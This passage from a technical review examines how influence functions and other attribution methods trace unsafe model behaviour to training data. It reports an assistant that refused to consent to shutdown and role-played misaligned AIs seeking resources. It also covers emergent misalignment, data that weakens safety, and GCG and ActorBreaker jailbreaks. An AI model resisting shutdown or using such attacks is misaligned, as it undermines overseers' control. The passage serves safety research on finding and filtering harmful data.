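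Heo and colleagues add the missing curve. If δ is the total parameter shift that the influence function predicts for a group, the change in the query's loss is approximately

∇fᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_f δ,

where ∇f is the query gradient and H_f is the curvature of the query's own loss. The first term is the ordinary sum of scores. The second is large when the group's members push the model in the same direction, and small when their effects cancel. In a classifier, two similar examples with the same label usually overlap, while two similar examples with different labels complement each other because together they help to locate the boundary between the classes.

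Tests of the correction covered six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network, and used groups deliberately built from similar examples. The ordinary sum ranked the groups well on MNIST but had almost no correlation with retraining in the harder settings. The corrected score had a higher correlation in all six, by up to 0.67. It still relies on the parameter shifts themselves adding up, which they may not do. In the TracIn case with 51 identical examples, adding up the tiny effects of removing each one would badly underestimate the effect of removing them all.

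Tests that remove small random subsets rarely expose this problem. If each subset contains 1 percent of the data, two particular near-duplicates are removed together in only about one test in 10,000. But a developer may want to know the effect of removing a whole website, which would remove thousands of similar pages at once. Averaging over those pages reduces the noise from random projections but doesn't correct for interactions between them. A method with an LDS near 1 could therefore still estimate the website's effect poorly.

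A developer can use a gradient store to compute the correction. They can add up the sketches in a group first, so each group needs one extra calculation instead of one for every pair of pages. They also need the curvature of the query's loss in the same compressed space, which they can compute when the query arrives.

Heo and colleagues used LoGra's compressed gradients in this way to choose 5 percent of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples for Llama-3.1-8B. After fine-tuning on the chosen examples, the model averaged 57.3 over seven benchmarks with ordinary influence scores, 63.0 with random selection, and 66.9 with the corrected scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ordinary scores led to 19.4 percent, less than half of what random selection achieved. The examples they ranked highest were too similar. The experiment shows that examples that are influential individually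 can make a poor training set together. It measures the value of adding data, so it doesn't show how well the correction predicts the effect of removing data from a large language model's training set.

### One run as a sample from many

Since training runs on the same data differ, *MAGIC* splits a method's average squared error into two parts:

(prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcomes.

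A better method can reduce only the first part. If retraining without some documents gives an average loss of 2.00, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs, a method that predicts 2.00 will still typically miss a given run's loss by about 0.03. Fixing every random choice in training removes this variation between runs.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead includes the variation in its definition of influence. It treats each training run as a sample from a distribution of possible models, and defines an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is missing. The change can be in the average output, its variance or the whole shape of the distribution, but LDS tests only the change in the average.

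A ranking based on average predictions can miss examples that stabilise training. In a small regression task, removing one such example made the model's predictions at a test point vary far more from run to run, but shifted their average only modestly compared with the example whose removal shifted it most. On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to choose images whose removal would make the model's outputs vary less, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

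On the same view, a method's failure to predict the effect of removing a single example may be due to noise in the test. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Suppose that losses vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that removing one document changes the average loss by 0.0001. A tester would need about 80,000 runs with the document and 80,000 without it for that change to be twice its standard error. With only a few hundred runs, a method could predict the change correctly and still appear useless. Using the same random seed for both versions reduces the noise, as long as the two runs stay similar.

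Mlodozeniec and colleagues also explain why influence functions can work without the bowl-shaped loss that their original derivation requires. They prove that if training continues long enough, with a suitably shrinking learning rate, and settles in a local minimum, the effect estimated by tracing an example through every training step approaches the influence function's estimate, except possibly in directions where the loss is flat. On a small dataset about the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two estimates reached about 0.9 late in training. Applying the influence function to one trained model then gives an approximate sample of the models that training without the example would have produced. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) extends distributional methods to large language models.

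Pretraining fits the theorem's assumptions poorly because it usually stops before the model settles in a minimum. Influence functions may still give useful scores for such a model, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

In the distributional view, a gradient store from one run is good evidence about that run if the method follows effects through the later steps, but it is only one sample of what usually happens. An example's influence varied a great deal between runs in Lee and colleagues' experiments, and a store from one run can't be used to measure that variation, even with longer sketches.

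*Bergson* recommends averaging scores over several training runs where possible. This is realistic for fine-tuning, where a developer could log a few runs with different batch orders and act only on examples or sources that rank highly in most of them. Pretraining usually has only one full-size run, so it is safer to act on patterns across whole sources.

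## What has influence analysis revealed about unsafe behaviour?

Researchers have used influence scores to trace several kinds of unsafe behaviour to training data. Nearly all of them computed the gradients after training, so their results show which questions a gradient store could help answer, but not how well one built during training would work. Some checked their findings by retraining a model without the suspect data, while others only read the top-ranked passages.

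### Why an assistant objected to being shut down

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* describes the best-known early case. When a user asked an early version of Anthropic's AI assistant to consent to being shut down, it refused and said it enjoyed living and learning. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to search pretraining text for the passages that most influenced this answer.

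The results depended on model size. In the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little else in common with it. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. The second described a man close to death in a desert. These passages shared few words with the query but had a similar theme. Translating the query into Korean and Turkish showed a similar trend. The English passages had almost no influence in the smallest model and more in larger ones.

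In two other conversations, the assistant played a misaligned AI that wanted to gather resources and defend itself. For the largest model, the most influential passages were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions from its training text. They found no near-identical sentences, so the imitation was more abstract than copying. They treat these results as only weak evidence that the model was not planning to protect itself, because the text from which it learned to plan might be spread over so many passages that none would rank highly.

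This analysis used only the final checkpoints of pretrained models, although the answers came from a fine-tuned assistant. The search covered only part of the pretraining text, and the analysis included no retraining. Nobody has shown that a model trained without such stories would agree to be shut down.

### Which bad advice does the most harm?

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming.

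In a 2025 paper, Jaburi and others traced this behaviour to individual training examples. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) lists the paper as a withdrawn conference submission. According to *Bergson*, removing the most influential examples reduced misalignment as much as, and sometimes more than, filtering with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and responses. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of a later version of the project.

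Misalignment is hard to turn into a query because no single text represents it. Paulo and colleagues built their query from the model's own answers:

1. Fine-tune OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers or education.
2. Ask the model 44 general questions and sample ten answers to each.
3. Have another language model rate every answer from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned).
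4. Subtract the question's average rating from each rating, and use the result to weight that answer's gradient.

If two answers to a question have ratings of 1 and 7, their weights are −3 and 3. Anything the answers share, such as being in English, largely cancels out, so the query gradient describes how the bad answer differs from the good one.

The training gradients came from the last checkpoint, so the method needs nothing from the middle of training. Paulo and colleagues compared gradients either with EK-FAC or by the cosine similarity of random projections, and EK-FAC was only slightly better. To test the scores, they removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model with 12 combinations of starting values and data order. These are the approximate results for career advice:

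| Examples removed (20 percent) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential | 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

All of the examples were bad advice, but some clearly did more damage than others. When Paulo and colleagues trained models on separate tenths of the data, misalignment generally rose with the influence score, including in the middle of the ranking. The misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the top tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the bottom tenth. But removing the worst fifth left a model that misbehaved 40 percent of the time, so the scores were more useful for ranking the data than for repairing the model.

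The ranking also depended on the model. Scores from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, far higher than Lee and colleagues found between training runs from scratch. Scores from different models usually correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some correlations were negative for the other two subjects. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally worked less well than using OLMo's own. This is a reason to analyse the model that misbehaved rather than a substitute.

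Paulo and colleagues could not explain what made an example influential. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to have higher influence scores, but selecting data by those qualities changed misalignment less than selecting by influence.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues looked for a similar link in models fine-tuned on insecure code. They compared the gradients of each model's harmful answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5 percent of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4 percent for a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50 percent. They did not retrain the finished models, so this part of their work shows an association but does not establish a cause.

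### Ordinary data that weakens safety

Harmless-looking data can also make a model more likely to answer dangerous requests. A 2024 study by He and others showed that fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, chosen by their gradients, raised the success rate of such requests to over 70 percent, compared with 13 percent for 100 random examples. The main experiment in *Follow the Gradient* searches for this kind of data in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set of 939,343 examples.

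Reddy and colleagues simplified LoRIF, which stores each layer's projected gradient as two short vectors. They kept gradient sketches from only the last four transformer blocks and compared them without a curvature correction. Sketching all of Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They also sketched 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset, clustered them, and removed the 20 percent of Tulu 3 whose gradients were most similar to the clusters. They call the remaining data SafeTulu.

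Both shortcuts could have hurt the results. Curvature can change a ranking, although Reddy and colleagues argue that it is unnecessary because they need only a ranking. They chose the last four blocks using a test on mathematics problems. Grosse and colleagues found that upper layers respond more to wording and middle layers more to abstract themes.

The filter still worked. Reddy and colleagues fine-tuned four models on each version of the data, with three random seeds, and attacked them with GCG. This method searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

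| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random 20 percent removed | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| 20 percent removed by a language model judge | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| 20 percent removed by He and others' gradient method | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

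ActorBreaker, an attack that starts with innocent questions and works towards a harmful one over several turns, also succeeded least often against SafeTulu. The improvements over the full dataset were smaller here, at 3 to 7 percentage points. Scores on general knowledge, coding, mathematics and medicine mostly stayed about the same.

All the gradients came from Qwen 3 0.6B, a small model that was not one of the four tested, so the experiment did not need mid-training gradients or the final models. It predicted which data would weaken models in general, rather than tracing what happened to one model. The success of such a small substitute seems to conflict with Paulo and colleagues' results. This may be because choosing which fifth of a varied dataset to remove depends on broad patterns that models share, while ranking thousands of similar pieces of bad advice depends on finer differences.

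Surprisingly, the filter removed about 40 percent of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two subsets that contain safety training data. One removed example was a one-line refusal of an illegal request. Such examples may resemble unsafe responses because they concern the same subjects. The method from He et al. tries to avoid this problem by subtracting each example's similarity to safe responses, but it was less effective in these tests.

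The filter and the judge also differed on mathematics data. The filter removed 7.9 percent of NuminaMath and 19.4 percent of a set of school-style word problems, while the judge removed about 15.5 percent of each. Within NuminaMath, the filter removed examples with Python error messages at 1.71 times the average rate. In another subset, it removed requests for simple Python functions at 1.74 times the average rate. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct tasks might reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they call these patterns suggestive. They retrained with the whole 20 percent removed, not with error messages or simple coding tasks alone removed.

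### Hazardous knowledge, token by token

*Bergson*'s token-removal test was also a safety study. It used a model whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data. *Bergson* fine-tuned this model on 130 million tokens, mostly related to hazardous knowledge, and used MAGIC to score each token by its effect on a test of biosecurity knowledge. Removing the top-ranked tokens and retraining raised the loss far more than removing random tokens did.

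Scores for individual tokens could let a developer remove a few sentences and keep the rest of a document. But this is the only study here that needed information from throughout training, because it used MAGIC. The test also compared the method only with random removal. A simple filter for technical terms might have found many of the same tokens, but nobody tested one.

### Would a cheaper search find the same data?

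A developer could search the text, run a classifier, have a language model read every example, or train a probe. A probe looks for a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as malice. If one of these methods finds the same data as influence analysis, storing gradients is hard to justify.

Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* provides some of the strongest evidence for the methods that need less compute. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, used each method to remove 6,000 examples, and retrained OLMo 3 7B.

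| Method | Share of risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Changes in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed slightly more of the risky examples than the activation method did, but left twice as much misalignment. It was therefore worse at identifying the examples that contributed most to the misalignment, even though identifying such examples is supposed to be the advantage of influence scores.

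When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly and better than EK-FAC did, but filtering with EK-FAC changed misalignment at least as much. Their influence query contrasted good answers with bad ones, which may have helped. When all the advice was bad, WildGuard had less to distinguish, and influence scores had a clearer advantage.

The evidence on probes is also mixed. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds, excluding the time to compute the curvature. In retraining tests, probes did better than influence functions when the training data resembled the behaviour under investigation, as with bad medical advice, but sometimes failed completely when it did not, as with mathematics solutions that contained mistakes.

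A hybrid method uses the probe's direction to define the query, then compares the query gradient with the training gradients as usual. It did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets tested. Since only the query changes, a developer could run this search on an existing gradient store. But on a real dataset of assistant conversations, the simple probe gave the best results. Fine-tuning on the 5 percent of examples the probe rated safest matched the instruction-following score from fine-tuning on the full dataset, and lowered the score for malicious behaviour from about 2.3 to 0.8.

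Other studies also favour simpler methods or show that influence functions need changes. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* uses probes to find preference data that taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing that data and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour. Traceprop's experiment with planted backdoor examples also favoured comparing internal representations. In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) found standard influence functions ineffective at locating the training records behind toxic language, and had to adapt the functions.

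Gradients have the clearest advantage over methods that use only the text. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (2025) points out that moderation classifiers mainly detect unsafe meaning and do not measure how much each example affects training. In the SafeTulu experiment, using the language model judge was barely better than training on the full dataset for the three smaller models. A keyword search for the shutdown query would probably have missed the story about Hal. But Reddy and colleagues did not compare SafeTulu with a probe, so gradients may not be the only way to find harmless-looking data that weakens safety.

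The cheapest method also depends on how many behaviours a developer wants to investigate. In Rosser and Lee's comparison across five behaviours, the judge cost more than EK-FAC and much more than the probe. A judge has to reread the dataset for each new behaviour, whereas a developer with stored gradients only has to compute a new query gradient. Probes could also avoid rereading the dataset if the developer saved each example's average activations.

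For some behaviours, no method worked. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven habits, including heavy use of bold text and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10 or 25 percent of examples that each method ranked highest generally reduced these habits no more than random removal did, except for refusing harmful requests. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings", yet removing the top 10 percent did not make the model tell users that their feelings are valid less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the model's use of bold text either.

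Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced most of these habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them as part of an assistant character, and that almost any assistant-style data brought that character out. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier checkpoint that had been trained on little assistant-style text. If they are right, a gradient store that covers only fine-tuning would miss the data from which the model first learned these habits.
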